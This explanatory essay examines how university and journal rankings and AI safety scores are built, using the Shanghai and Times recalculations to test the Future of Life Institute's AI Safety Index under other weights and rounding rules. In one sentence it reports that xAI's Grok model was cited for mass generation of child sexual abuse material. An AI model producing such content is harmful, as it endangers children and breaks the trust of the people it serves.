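# What the failures of journal and university rankings teach about AI safety scores and leaderboards

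## How rankings and safety scores are made

A ranking lists universities, journals, companies or AI models in order, usually by a number that its makers have calculated for each. Most often this number is a composite indicator, which combines several measurements, or indicators, generally in a weighted average. Journals and universities have been scored this way for decades, and statisticians have analyzed and recalculated the best-known scores. AI companies and their models now receive similar scores for safety. For example, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to nine companies, the highest a C+.

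*Higher Education Rankings* (Saisana and D'Hombres, 2008), a study for the European Commission's research service, notes that a single number shows at a glance where a university stands in the world. The number can also mislead badly, because most rankings apply a simple formula to subjectively chosen indicators. Prospective students may still rely on it, and governing bodies sometimes seize on it because they have no more sensitive measure.

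### Counting papers and citations

University and journal rankings draw much of their data from bibliometrics, the counting of publications and the citations they receive. Researchers in scientometrics, the field that studies science through such counts, have produced many of the measures used in rankings and much of the criticism of rankings.

*A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (Mingers and Leydesdorff, 2015) traces scientometrics to Eugene Garfield, who in the 1950s proposed a *Science Citation Index*, a database of which papers cite which. He wanted to help researchers find literature by letting someone who knew one useful paper look up the later papers that cited it. Citation counts were later used for evaluation because governments wanted to monitor research performance, peer review was expensive and open to favouritism, and the counts were already available. They now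 affect jobs, promotions, grants and league tables.

Even a measure as simple as citations per paper depends on the database used. Mingers and Leydesdorff checked the publication record of one of them in two databases. Web of Science, the commercial descendant of Garfield's index, showed 19.1 citations per paper for the papers it covered. Google Scholar, which searches the web for references, showed 56.2 for practically the same papers. Coverage also varies by field. Web of Science held 89% of the biomedical work that British academics submitted to a national research assessment in 2001, but 13% of the work in the arts and humanities.

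Averages are also a problem because a few papers collect a large share of all citations. Leydesdorff and Milojević (2012), in *Scientometrics*, advise against using the mean. They cite a recalculation in which *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* came out well ahead of *Nature* and *Science* on a percentile-based measure, although the other two scored three times higher on the usual average. Comparing disciplines is even harder, because biomedical researchers cite far more than mathematicians do. Fire and Guestrin, in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* (2019), analysed more than 2,600 research fields and found citation measures unhelpful for comparing researchers in different fields, or even in the same department.

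### Building a composite indicator

Suppose a newspaper wants to rank three invented universities, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Its editors have to decide what they mean by a good university and then choose indicators, which are things they can count to represent it. They pick citations per paper to measure research and teaching staff per 100 students to measure teaching. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns that defining the concept and choosing the indicators may take up to two thirds of the effort. These steps deserve the time because a university can employ many teachers who teach badly, and no later calculation will reveal it. A measurement's construct validity is how well it captures the concept it is named after.

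The maker must also decide at this stage what to do about missing data. They can drop the case or estimate the value, but both are risky if data are missing for reasons related to their value. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual in the field, gives the example of rich households that are less likely to report their income. No statistical test can establish that this is happening. The same problem arises when a company leaves a survey question about its safety practices blank.

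Citations and teachers come in different units, so the editors put both on a common scale. The usual method, min-max, gives the lowest value 0 and the highest 100:

rescaled value = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

They then multiply each rescaled value by its weight and add up the results.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per paper | 12 | 9 | 2 |
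| Citations, rescaled | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Teaching staff per 100 students | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Staff, rescaled | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Score, weights 50% citations and 50% staff | 70 | 85 | 0 |
| Score, weights 70% citations and 30% staff | 82 | 79 | 0 |

With equal weights, Birch wins comfortably. If the editors think research matters more and give citations over two thirds of the weight, say 70%, Alder wins. The universities are the same in both cases, and neither set of weights contains a mistake. According to the OECD handbook, weights are value judgements whatever method produces them, including equal weights, which may only hide the lack of a better basis.

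The choice of scale can also change the ranking. Suppose Cedar hires enough teachers to have 6 per 100 students, the same as Alder. The lowest staffing value is now 6, so Alder's rescaled staffing score drops from 40 to 0, and under the 70/30 weights Birch leads Alder again, by 79 to 70. A change at the university at the bottom of the table has changed which one is at the top. Other methods have drawbacks too. Standardisation, which measures each value's distance from the average in standard deviations, gives extreme results more influence. Replacing values with ranks limits that influence but discards the size of the gaps between values.

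Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo explain in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* (2011) that a weight in a weighted sum works as an exchange rate. Most people take it for a statement of importance. Under the newspaper's equal weights, one more teacher per 100 students adds as much to a university's score as two more citations per paper. Under the 70/30 weights, the same teacher adds only as much as about 0.86 citations per paper. Few editors would think of their weights as setting this rate, and fewer would know how to defend it.

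An indicator's influence on an index depends on how widely its scores vary and how much it overlaps with other indicators, as well as on its nominal weight, the share that the index's makers say they give it. If nearly all universities have about the same staffing score, staffing can hardly change their order even with half the weight. Overlap increases the influence of whatever the indicators have in common. The OECD handbook describes an index of firms' readiness for online business that included the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website. The two had a correlation of 0.88, so whatever they both measured counted nearly twice. Whether that is an error depends on whether one regards internet use and having a website as separate achievements, and the correlation can't be used to decide that.

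Many composites also group their indicators into domains, each with its own subtotal or grade. An "equally weighted" composite may then give equal weight to each indicator or to each domain. If one domain has ten indicators and another has four, equal indicator weights give the larger domain two and a half times the weight of the smaller. Equal domain weights make each indicator in the smaller domain count for more than each one in the larger.

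### Letting strength make up for weakness

When scores are added up, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which matters a good deal for safety. Statisticians call this compensatory aggregation. A university with 90 for research and 10 for teaching gets the same average, 50, as one with 50 for each.

With a geometric mean, which multiplies the two values and takes the square root, a high value compensates less for a low one. The uneven university gets 30, while the even one still gets 50. Low scorers then gain most by improving their worst area. A high value still offsets a low one to some extent, and the OECD handbook recommends neither kind of average when the maker believes that a gain in one dimension cannot make up for a loss in another.

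One alternative, which goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, compares candidates two at a time and counts each indicator's weight as votes for the candidate that does better on it. Saltelli and colleagues reproduce an example with three countries and five indicators, in which solid waste has a third of the weight and income per head, unemployment, income disparity and crime have a sixth each. Country A has less waste, disparity and crime than country B, so it beats B by two thirds to one third. B's income is nearly double A's, but the size of a lead doesn't count. Country C beats both A and B by the same margin, so it ranks first.

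Here weights do express importance. But country C still wins despite having the lowest income and the highest crime rate of the three (80, against 40 and 52). A rule that ignores the size of differences counts a very large failure or success the same as a small one. Anyone who wants a serious failing to block a good result has to add that condition to the rule, for instance by setting a minimum that every candidate must reach.

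How much each measurement should count is especially unsettled in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that gains in safety can reduce a model's accuracy, that gains in privacy can reduce its fairness, and that no framework exists for handling these trade-offs. Anyone who averages such measurements into one score is still choosing how much a gain in one offsets a loss in another.

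### Scores, ranks and grades

A score is a number on a scale. A rank is a position relative to the others on the list, and a grade is the band a score falls into. Converting a score to a rank or grade discards information.

EuroSafeAI grades AI models on its web page *Research Output*, giving an A for 80 points or more and a B for 65 to 79. On that scale, the invented universities Alder and Birch would get an A and a B respectively under the 70/30 weights, with a difference of three points. Under equal weights, Birch would get the A and Alder the B, with a difference of fifteen. A reader who sees only the ranks or letter grades cannot tell the three-point gap from the fifteen-point one.

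The gaps between ranks are uneven in real tables too. In the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which scores companies on a scale up to 4.3, the Chinese company Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, both with a D-. Meta, in fourth place, scored 1.32, so it led Z.ai by 0.44, while Z.ai led Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Yet ranks and letter grades are what people repeat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the top three companies' grades and reported that Elon Musk's xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh. A company can lose places without changing anything, if others overtake it, so the change of rank alone would not have shown that xAI's grade had also fallen, from D to F.

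### Four recurring failures

Research on journal and university rankings has documented four failures in particular, two of which concern weights and time periods. The weights may be arbitrary, meaning that another defensible set would change who comes first, as happened with Alder and Birch. The result may also depend on the citation window, the span of years over which papers or citations count. A short window penalises fields whose papers take longer to be cited.

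The third failure is gaming, which means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, because people start working to improve the number. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its usual wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities.

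The Matthew effect is the tendency of people who are already recognised to receive further recognition beyond what their work explains. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1968, and the name comes from the verse in Matthew's gospel about giving to those who have. Leydesdorff and Milojević write that heavily cited authors and papers attract more citations partly because they already have so many. A ranking that counts citations therefore measures some mixture of quality and earlier fame, and a high place in it can add to that fame.

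### Company scorecards and model leaderboards

AI safety scores come in two kinds, and they grade different things.

A lab scorecard grades a company on its safety practices, policies and disclosures. Nonprofits and academics compile these scorecards, largely from published documents and from questionnaires that companies can choose not to answer. Journalists report the grades, business customers can use them to compare suppliers, and the compilers hope companies will act on their recommendations. Seven outside experts use their judgement to grade companies in six domains for the AI Safety Index. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University started, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), a trade-press report, said the grades raise questions about vendors' governance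 but cautioned that they do not certify how safely an individual model performs in use.

A leaderboard ranks the models themselves, by their results on tests or in users' votes. Nonprofits, university groups and companies all make leaderboards, and the readers are mostly people who build models or choose between them. The Risk Index, introduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages six tests of high-risk behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines several safety tests. EuroSafeAI's Alignment Index gives equal weight to four dimensions that the group derives partly from European law. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, ranks general quality, not safety, but its methods have been scrutinised more closely than those of most safety leaderboards.

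The Future of Life Institute's company grades depend partly on model scores. Its Current Harms domain includes HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks as indicators. An error in testing a model or averaging its scores can therefore affect the grade of the company that made it.

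## The Shanghai and Times rankings under different weights

Alder and Birch swapped places when the editors changed two weights, but that example is invented and proves little about real rankings. In the late 2000s, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recalculated the two best-known world university rankings, Shanghai and Times, with different weights, indicators and rules. A few universities stayed at or near the top under almost every method, but more than half of the others moved so much that their rank meant very little.

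### How the makers built the two rankings

Shanghai Jiao Tong University has published the Academic Ranking of World Universities, usually called the Shanghai ranking, since 2003. Its makers wanted to know how far China's leading universities lagged behind the world's best, especially in research. The Times Higher Education Supplement, a British newspaper for academics, started its own ranking in 2004. Politicians soon used such rankings for other purposes. Saisana and D'Hombres report that France's minister for higher education often justified reforms by pointing out that no French university was in the top 20.

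In the 2007 edition of the Shanghai ranking, Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals made up 30% of the score, with 10% for alumni who had won one and 20% for people on the staff when they won. Prizes and degrees from earlier decades counted for less. The number of researchers on a list of the most cited in 21 subjects counted for 20%. Articles in *Nature* and *Science* counted for another 20%, as did articles in two large citation indexes. The last 10% was for the other five results divided by the number of academic staff. On each indicator, the best university got 100, and each of the others got its own result as a percentage of the best one.

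Half of the Times score came from opinion surveys. A survey of academics, who named up to 30 universities in their own region that they thought best in their field, counted for 40%, and a survey of employers counted for 10%. Citations per staff member and the ratio of staff to students counted for 20% each, and the proportions of foreign staff and foreign students for 5% each.

Both rankings had changed their original weights by 2005. In 2004 the makers of the Shanghai ranking cut the weight of the result adjusted for staff numbers from 20% to 10% and gave the other 10% to a new indicator for alumni prizes. In 2005 the Times cut the weight of its survey of academics from 50% to 40% to make room for a survey of employers. Both rankings then kept their weights through 2008, but the Times shortened its citation window from ten years to five in 2006 and changed its citation database and scaling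 method in 2007. The University of Adelaide rose 40 places that year, and it was hard to tell whether the university had improved or the new method had raised its rank. Times Higher Education and QS, the consultancy that had run its surveys, have published separate rankings since 2010.

### Recalculating the ranks 130 times

A robustness analysis recalculates a ranking under many defensible choices of method to see which positions survive. Anyone can do one for an index that publishes its component scores, whether the index covers universities or, like the AI Safety Index, AI companies. Saisana and D’Hombres used the 88 universities that were in both the Shanghai top 100 and the Times top 200 in 2007. They varied three choices at once:

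- **Indicators:** they kept all of them, or left out one at a time.
- **Weights:** they used the published weights, equal weights, weights calculated from the correlations between indicators, or the weights that suited each university best within set limits.
- **Rule:** they used an ordinary average, a geometric mean, or a count of how many rivals a university beats on each indicator.

The last kind of weights works only with the ordinary average, so there are ten combinations of weights and rule. Each ranking has six indicators, which can be used all together or with any one left out. That makes seven sets of indicators and 70 scenarios for each ranking. The researchers also pooled the twelve indicators of both rankings, which gave 13 sets and 130 scenarios.

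Harvard was in the top five in all 130 scenarios, with a median rank of first. Cambridge was in the top five in 98% of them and MIT in 81%. The University of Pennsylvania always came between 11th and 15th. Ranks further down the list were much less certain. For each university, the researchers took the range of ranks that covered 90% of the scenarios. If that range spanned 22 places or more, a quarter of the list, they concluded that the university had no meaningful rank. Of the 88 universities, 50 had ranges that wide. The researchers chose the 22-place limit themselves because no accepted one existed, but some of the ranges are far wider.

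| University | Times rank among the 88 | Shanghai rank among the 88 | Median rank, 130 scenarios | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 13 | 30 | 25 | 18 to 67 |
| McGill | 12 | 55 | 29 | 18 to 66 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | 84 | 27 | 49 | 28 to 80 |
| Paris VI | 74 | 37 | 55 | 35 to 71 |

Depending on the weights, McGill University in Montreal could rank among the top twenty universities in the group or in the bottom third. It was 18 places behind Paris VI in the Shanghai ranking, but either university could rank anywhere from 35th to 66th, and McGill has the better median rank. The 18-place gap is therefore not reliable evidence that Paris VI is the better university.

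Saisana and D'Hombres called a published rank biased if it was more than 13 places from the university's median rank across their scenarios. By that test, the Shanghai ranking misplaced 33 universities and the Times 26. But those scenarios drew on all twelve indicators from the two rankings, and each ranking uses only six. When the researchers compared each ranking only with scenarios built from its own six indicators, the numbers fell to 6 for Shanghai and 10 for the Times. Most of the supposed bias therefore came from the choice of indicators rather than from how each ranking combined them. The pooled list covers more aspects of a university than either ranking, which is a reason to prefer it, but the median it produces is no more a university's true rank than the median from either set of six.

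The study also matters for politicians who quote these tables. Its journal version, *Rickety numbers* (Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli, 2011), concluded that the rankings cannot support claims about individual universities or countries. Comparisons between large regions, such as Europe and the United States, were more robust.

### Which choices moved the ranks

Changing only the weights had a fairly small effect on the Shanghai ranking. When Saisana and D'Hombres gave its six indicators equal weights, half of the universities moved by two places or fewer, and the most affected tenth moved by eight or more. The same change to the Times ranking moved half of the universities by up to six places and the most affected tenth by at least 17. Leaving out the Times's survey of academics moved the most affected tenth by at least 23 places.

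In the Shanghai ranking, the rule for combining scores mattered more than the weights. Keeping the published weights but switching to a geometric mean moved the median university nine places. The University of Michigan, which was 20th, ranked between 11th and 30th in 63% of the 70 Shanghai scenarios and between 66th and 70th in another 20%. Few scenarios placed it between those two ranges.

The prize indicators probably explain this. Some universities in the group had no staff laureates, and one zero can ruin an otherwise excellent result under a geometric mean. When the researchers left out staff prizes, the median university moved four places with either the geometric mean or the ordinary average.

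This affects how far the study's totals can be relied on. On Shanghai's own indicators, 52 universities had no meaningful rank, but some of that instability comes from a rule that treats a lack of Nobel laureates as an almost complete failure. Few people would defend that rule for universities, though someone grading companies on safety might well want a zero to count that heavily. Choosing the scenarios for a robustness analysis takes judgement, and a critic can make any ranking look fragile by including enough strange ones.

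### Stated weight and actual influence

The Shanghai weights could change a lot with little effect on the ranking because universities that do well on one indicator tend to do well on the others. In the 2008 data, the average correlation between two indicators was 0.68, compared with 0.24 in the Times ranking.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed a way to measure how much each indicator really influences a score. They call it the main effect: the share of the variation in the final score that would be expected to vanish if one indicator were held fixed. With *y* for the final score, *x* for the indicator and V for variance, the usual measure of spread, it is

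main effect of *x* = V(E(*y* | *x*)) / V(*y*)

The term E(*y* | *x*) is the average final score of universities with a given value of the indicator. If this average rises steeply as the indicator rises, the main effect is close to 1. If the average stays the same, the main effect is 0. When the relation is a straight line, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the score.

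The paper illustrates this with a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administrative work, and gives all three equal weight. If the three are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1 each, the total has a variance of 9. Holding publications fixed would remove 7 of the 9, so their main effect is 78%. Holding teaching fixed would remove 1, so its main effect is 11%. (The paper gives 1.6%, which must be a slip, because the main effects of uncorrelated indicators in a sum add up to 100%.) The dean wanted the three criteria to count equally, but the ratings depend mostly on publications.

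Rescaling the three scores so that each has a variance of 1 may still leave them with unequal influence, because the scores can be correlated. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with both, the variance of the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + (2 × 0.7) = 4.4. Holding publications fixed removes 1, or 23%, of that variance. Holding teaching fixed removes 2.89, or 66%, because it also removes the part of administration that varies with teaching. Teaching therefore has almost three times the influence of publications, even though the weights are equal.

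Paruolo and colleagues calculated main effects for the 2008 editions of both university rankings. Correlated indicators account for some of the same variation, so their main effects add up to more than 1. The last column rescales them to total 100%, apart from rounding.

| Indicator | Stated weight | Main effect | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shanghai** | | | |
| Alumni prizes | 10% | 0.65 | 14% |
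| Staff prizes | 20% | 0.72 | 16% |
| Highly cited researchers | 20% | 0.85 | 19% |
| Articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 20% | 0.88 | 19% |
| Articles in citation indexes | 20% | 0.70 | 15% |
| Result adjusted for staff numbers | 10% | 0.76 | 17% |
| **Times** | | | |
| Survey of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Survey of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per member of staff | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
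| Foreign staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| Foreign students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

In the Shanghai ranking, indicators weighted at 10% and 20% have much the same influence. The mismatch between weight and influence is more troubling in the Times ranking. Its only indicator of teaching, the ratio of staff to students, had less than half the influence that its weight suggests, while the employers' survey had more than twice the influence suggested by its own weight. Employers and academics tended to favour the same universities, so their surveys reinforced each other.

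Some gaps in the table are not faults. Unequal weights would differ from main effects even if all indicators had the same spread and no correlation, because variance depends on the square of the weight, so doubling a weight would quadruple the main effect. Paruolo and colleagues also reduce each ranking's mismatch to one number, 0.36 for Shanghai and 0.42 for the Times, and conclude that Shanghai is more consistent with its declared aims. That difference is too small to be strong evidence, since changing a technical setting in the estimate moves the figure between 0.26 and 0.50 for Shanghai and between 0.29 and 0.55 for the Times.

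### Why new weights may not repair the mismatch

The dean can solve the second problem by giving publications 46% of the weight and the other two 27% each, so that all three have the same main effect. Stronger correlations can make it impossible to equalize the effects by changing the weights.

If two indicators have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, the maker of an index can't give the first twice the influence of the second without giving the second a negative weight, which would mean taking points away from universities for doing well on it. The most the maker can do without a negative weight is put all the weight on the first. The score is then identical to the first indicator, whose main effect is 1. But the second still has a main effect of 0.64, the square of 0.8, because universities that do well on one usually do well on the other.

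Paruolo and colleagues ran this check on five indices, using the straight-line version of the main effect. For both university rankings, the intended balance would require some negative weights. The same was true of the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index and an index of African governance. Only an index of sustainability could have reached its intended balance with positive weights. If an index can't, its makers can drop an indicator, change the rule for combining indicators, or stop presenting the weights as showing how important each indicator is.

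The example with two indicators also shows a limit of the main effect, which can be large even for an indicator with no weight. The main effect measures how closely the score follows an indicator, not how much a university would gain by improving on it. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that universities could use main effects to decide where to intervene, but that works only if the correlated indicators rise together. A university that raises its staffing score by ten points and changes nothing else gains ten points times the stated weight, whatever the main effect is.

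### Choosing weights to suit a university

If weights are a matter of judgement, someone could choose them to produce a particular winner. In *How Reliable are University Rankings?*, Dasdan, Van Lare and Zivaljevic (2020) tested how far this can go, using 1995 data on 609 American colleges and universities. The data cover 11 indicators, including rejection rates, graduation rates and the share of alumni who donate. For each university, they used a computer to search for non-negative weights that would rank it first.

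Each of 45 universities could come first under some set of weights if ties counted, and 28 could win outright. One of the 28 was 536th under equal weights. The winning weights can look odd. Emory University comes first if the share of staff with PhDs and the ratio of staff to students each get about 36% of the weight, and six of the other indicators get none. The University of Pennsylvania, which usually did much better than Emory, can't even tie for first under any weights.

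Dasdan and colleagues conclude that rankings of this kind are unreliable and easy to game, but another of their experiments supports a milder view. They drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and, using ordinary averages, found Caltech first in about 55% of them and Harvard in about 42%. Only about a dozen universities ever came first. With these data, someone who picks weights without looking at the results will therefore nearly always put Caltech or Harvard first. The danger is that someone picks the weights after seeing the results, and a reader who sees only the final weights can't tell whether that happened.

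### The compilers' defence

Compilers can fairly reply that they publish their weights, that weights are value judgements people may disagree about, and that the best universities still rank highest under different weights.

In a 2009 report quoted by Paruolo and colleagues, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi call openness one of the strengths of composite indices, but object that the makers seldom spell out or justify what their weights imply. In the Times ranking, for example, anyone could look up the 20% weight for staff per student, and most readers would have concluded that teaching decided about a fifth of the result. That conclusion can be shown to be false, unlike the value judgement behind the weight.

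The claim that the top ranks are stable is largely true. Hall and Miller note in *Modeling the variability of rankings* that a few leading institutions often keep their exact ranks even after extensive revisions to the data. *Ranking Rankings* (2018), a blog post, compared how far the top thirty universities moved between the last two editions of each global ranking and found the Shanghai table the most stable. The claim is weaker for the Times. On the Times's own six indicators, MIT, ranked 10th, had a range from 2nd to 25th, and Stanford, ranked 18th, had a range from 4th to 37th.

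A stable top is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems. The Shanghai table was bound to change slowly because some of its data hardly changed. Its list of highly cited researchers covered 1981 to 1999 in every edition from 2003 to 2007, and its prizes went back to the 1910s. Five of its six indicators, with 90% of the weight, also favour large universities. Johns Hopkins was in the top 20 overall but ranked more than 60 places lower on the one indicator that adjusts for staff numbers, while Basel was 82nd overall and 27th on that indicator. With equal weights, five of the six indicators would still favour large universities, so a test that only changes the weights would barely detect this bias.

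Readers are more likely to use a ranking to compare universities such as McGill and Paris VI, where the ranks are least reliable, than to learn that Harvard is a leading university. Saisana and D'Hombres add that most European students could not use the Shanghai ranking to identify the best university in their own country.

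## The AI Safety Index recalculated

The Future of Life Institute publishes less about its scores than the makers of the Shanghai and Times rankings did. Its index gives each AI company an overall score to two decimal places and a letter grade in each of six domains, but it doesn't include the numbers behind those letters. The published scores and grades are still enough to repeat some of the tests researchers ran on the university rankings. In the Summer 2026 edition, the order of the first four companies holds up well. The next three are so close that small choices in the calculation change their order, and several of the overall grades depend on how the institute rounds.

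### How the panel grades the companies

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators until June 3, 2026. Most of it came from documents that the companies had published, and some from news reports, outside research and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test them
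- Current Harms (9): results on other groups' safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarking, incidents and military use
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of a company's published rules for managing severe risks
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- Governance & Accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
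- Information Sharing (10): disclosures, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation

The seven reviewers read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so a reviewer can base most of a grade on one indicator and almost ignore another. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

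| Company | Score | Overall | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
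| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

### Rounding down

The Summer 2026 edition doesn't include domain scores, but the Future of Life Institute published them in Summer 2025, and they show how it assigns letter grades. A company gets the highest grade whose value its score reaches. OpenAI scored 2.2 for Risk Assessment, so it got a C (2.0), even though its score was closer to a C+ (2.3).

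This matters most at the bottom of the scale, because an F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, about twice the width of any other grade. In Existential Safety that summer, OpenAI scored 0.67 and DeepSeek scored 0, and both got an F. Google DeepMind, a tenth of a point above OpenAI, got a D-.

If the institute gave each company the nearest letter instead of rounding down, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+ in the 2026 edition. Z.ai and Alibaba would each have a D, xAI and DeepSeek a D-, and only Mistral would fail. The two results that news reports repeated most, that no company did better than a C+ and that three failed, both depend on rounding down.

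Rounding the average down can give a company a grade that most of the panel didn't choose. If six of seven reviewers gave a company a D- and the seventh gave it an F, the average would be 0.6, and the company would get an F. The institute can defend the rule, since students normally have to reach a grade boundary to get the grade, but reviewers' letters go into these scores as exact values.

### Rebuilding the ranking from its letters

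Anyone can convert the published letter grades back into numbers and average them. The results are approximate because each letter stands for a range of scores, and nine companies are too few for fine statistical conclusions. Applied to the Summer 2025 grades as a check, the method understates every company's score by less than 0.2 and leaves the order unchanged.

| Company | Published score | Average of letters | Average without Current Harms |
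|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

In the 2026 edition, Alibaba passes Z.ai, and no other pair changes places. The two companies have the same letter grade in five domains, and Alibaba has a better grade in Governance & Accountability, so no set of weights applied to these grades could put Z.ai ahead. Z.ai's published lead of 0.01 must come from decimals that the institute does not print.

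Some of those decimals are in Z.ai's three Fs. Its overall score of 0.88 means that its six domain scores add up to about 5.3. Its letter grades account for 3.4 of that, and the decimals dropped from its three passing grades could add at most another 0.9. The three Fs must therefore add up to at least about one point, which means the reviewers found something to credit in at least one of those domains.

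Leaving out Current Harms moves xAI from seventh place to fifth when the ranking is calculated from letter grades. The published numerical scores make this less certain, because each letter covers a range of scores. Subtracting each company's possible Current Harms scores from its published total leaves an average of 0.64 to 0.78 for xAI, 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai, and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba. xAI is certain to be fifth only if its F in Current Harms represents a score below about 0.3.

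Few people would want a safety index without Current Harms, and reviewers gave xAI an F there, citing reports of mass generation of child sexual abuse material with its Grok model. Leaving it out shows how much xAI's rank depends on that one grade, but gives no reason to think that xAI deserves fifth place. Leaving out any other single domain doesn't change the letter-based order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba tie without Governance & Accountability. Weighting each domain by its number of indicators doesn't change that order either.

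The order at the top of the table depends much less on the weights. Anthropic has the best letter grade, or ties for it, in all six domains. The institute reports that OpenAI was ahead in Risk Assessment, but both companies got a C+, so the difference is less than 0.4. Even if the difference were close to 0.4, Risk Assessment would need more than half of the total weight for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic, if the other five domains shared the rest equally. OpenAI matches or beats Google DeepMind in every domain, and Google DeepMind beats Meta in every domain. Meta trails Z.ai and Alibaba only in Current Harms, which would need about 39% of the total weight for Alibaba to overtake Meta.

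Only a few universities kept their ranks this consistently across the 130 scenarios. But new weights can't correct an error that affects all six grades. The same small panel graded every domain from evidence the institute selected, and a reviewer who thinks well of a company may grade it generously in every domain.

### When a failure cannot be offset

The index averages its domain grades, so Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing partly offsets its D+ in Existential Safety. A geometric mean of the published letter grades gives zero to the six companies with at least one F. The other three keep their order, with Anthropic at 2.45, OpenAI at 2.05 and Google DeepMind at 1.87.

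That result depends on treating every F as zero. If an F counts as 0.35, the middle of its range, Meta gets 0.99 and the other five companies rank behind it in the same order as in the ordinary average of the letters. The number chosen for F therefore matters more here than the choice of rule.

The exact domain scores from Summer 2025 allow a fairer test. xAI came fourth that summer with 1.23, ahead of Meta with 1.06. xAI scored 0 for Risk Assessment but offset it with 2.3 for Information Sharing and 1.85 for Governance & Accountability. Meta had no zeros. Under a geometric mean, xAI's zero reduces its overall score to 0, while Meta gets 0.94 and moves up to fourth place.

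Which order is better depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing between suppliers might let strengths in some areas make up for weaknesses in others, but someone who fears a catastrophe has little reason to let good disclosure make up for publishing no tests for dangerous capabilities.

### What each domain contributes

Equal weighting gives each domain a nominal weight of about 17%. The next table shows how widely the letter grades vary in each domain and how closely they follow the published overall score. The squared correlation is the straight-line version of the main effect.

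| Domain | Highest and lowest letter | Standard deviation | Squared correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ to F | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Current Harms | B- to F | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- to F | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Existential Safety | D+ to F | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Governance & Accountability | B to F | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Information Sharing | B+ to D- | 0.95 | 0.96 |

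Grades for Existential Safety have by far the smallest spread of any domain. The top two companies have the same grade, Google DeepMind has a lower one, and the other six all have an F. The institute highlights this domain as an addition to what the leading governance frameworks cover, and calls proactive planning for existential risk a pressing need. Yet removing it would not change the order of the companies' letter averages. Its squared correlation is still high because the three companies that did best in it also did best in nearly every other domain.

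A small spread may be accurate. If no company has a credible plan for controlling superhuman AI, an honest grader has to give them all low marks. The panel found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

The domain also has a large effect on the grades, though not on the ranks. Without it, Anthropic's average would be between 2.85 and 2.93, a B- even after rounding down. The highest-scoring company therefore gets a B- or a C+ depending on whether a safety index should grade preparations for systems that do not exist yet.

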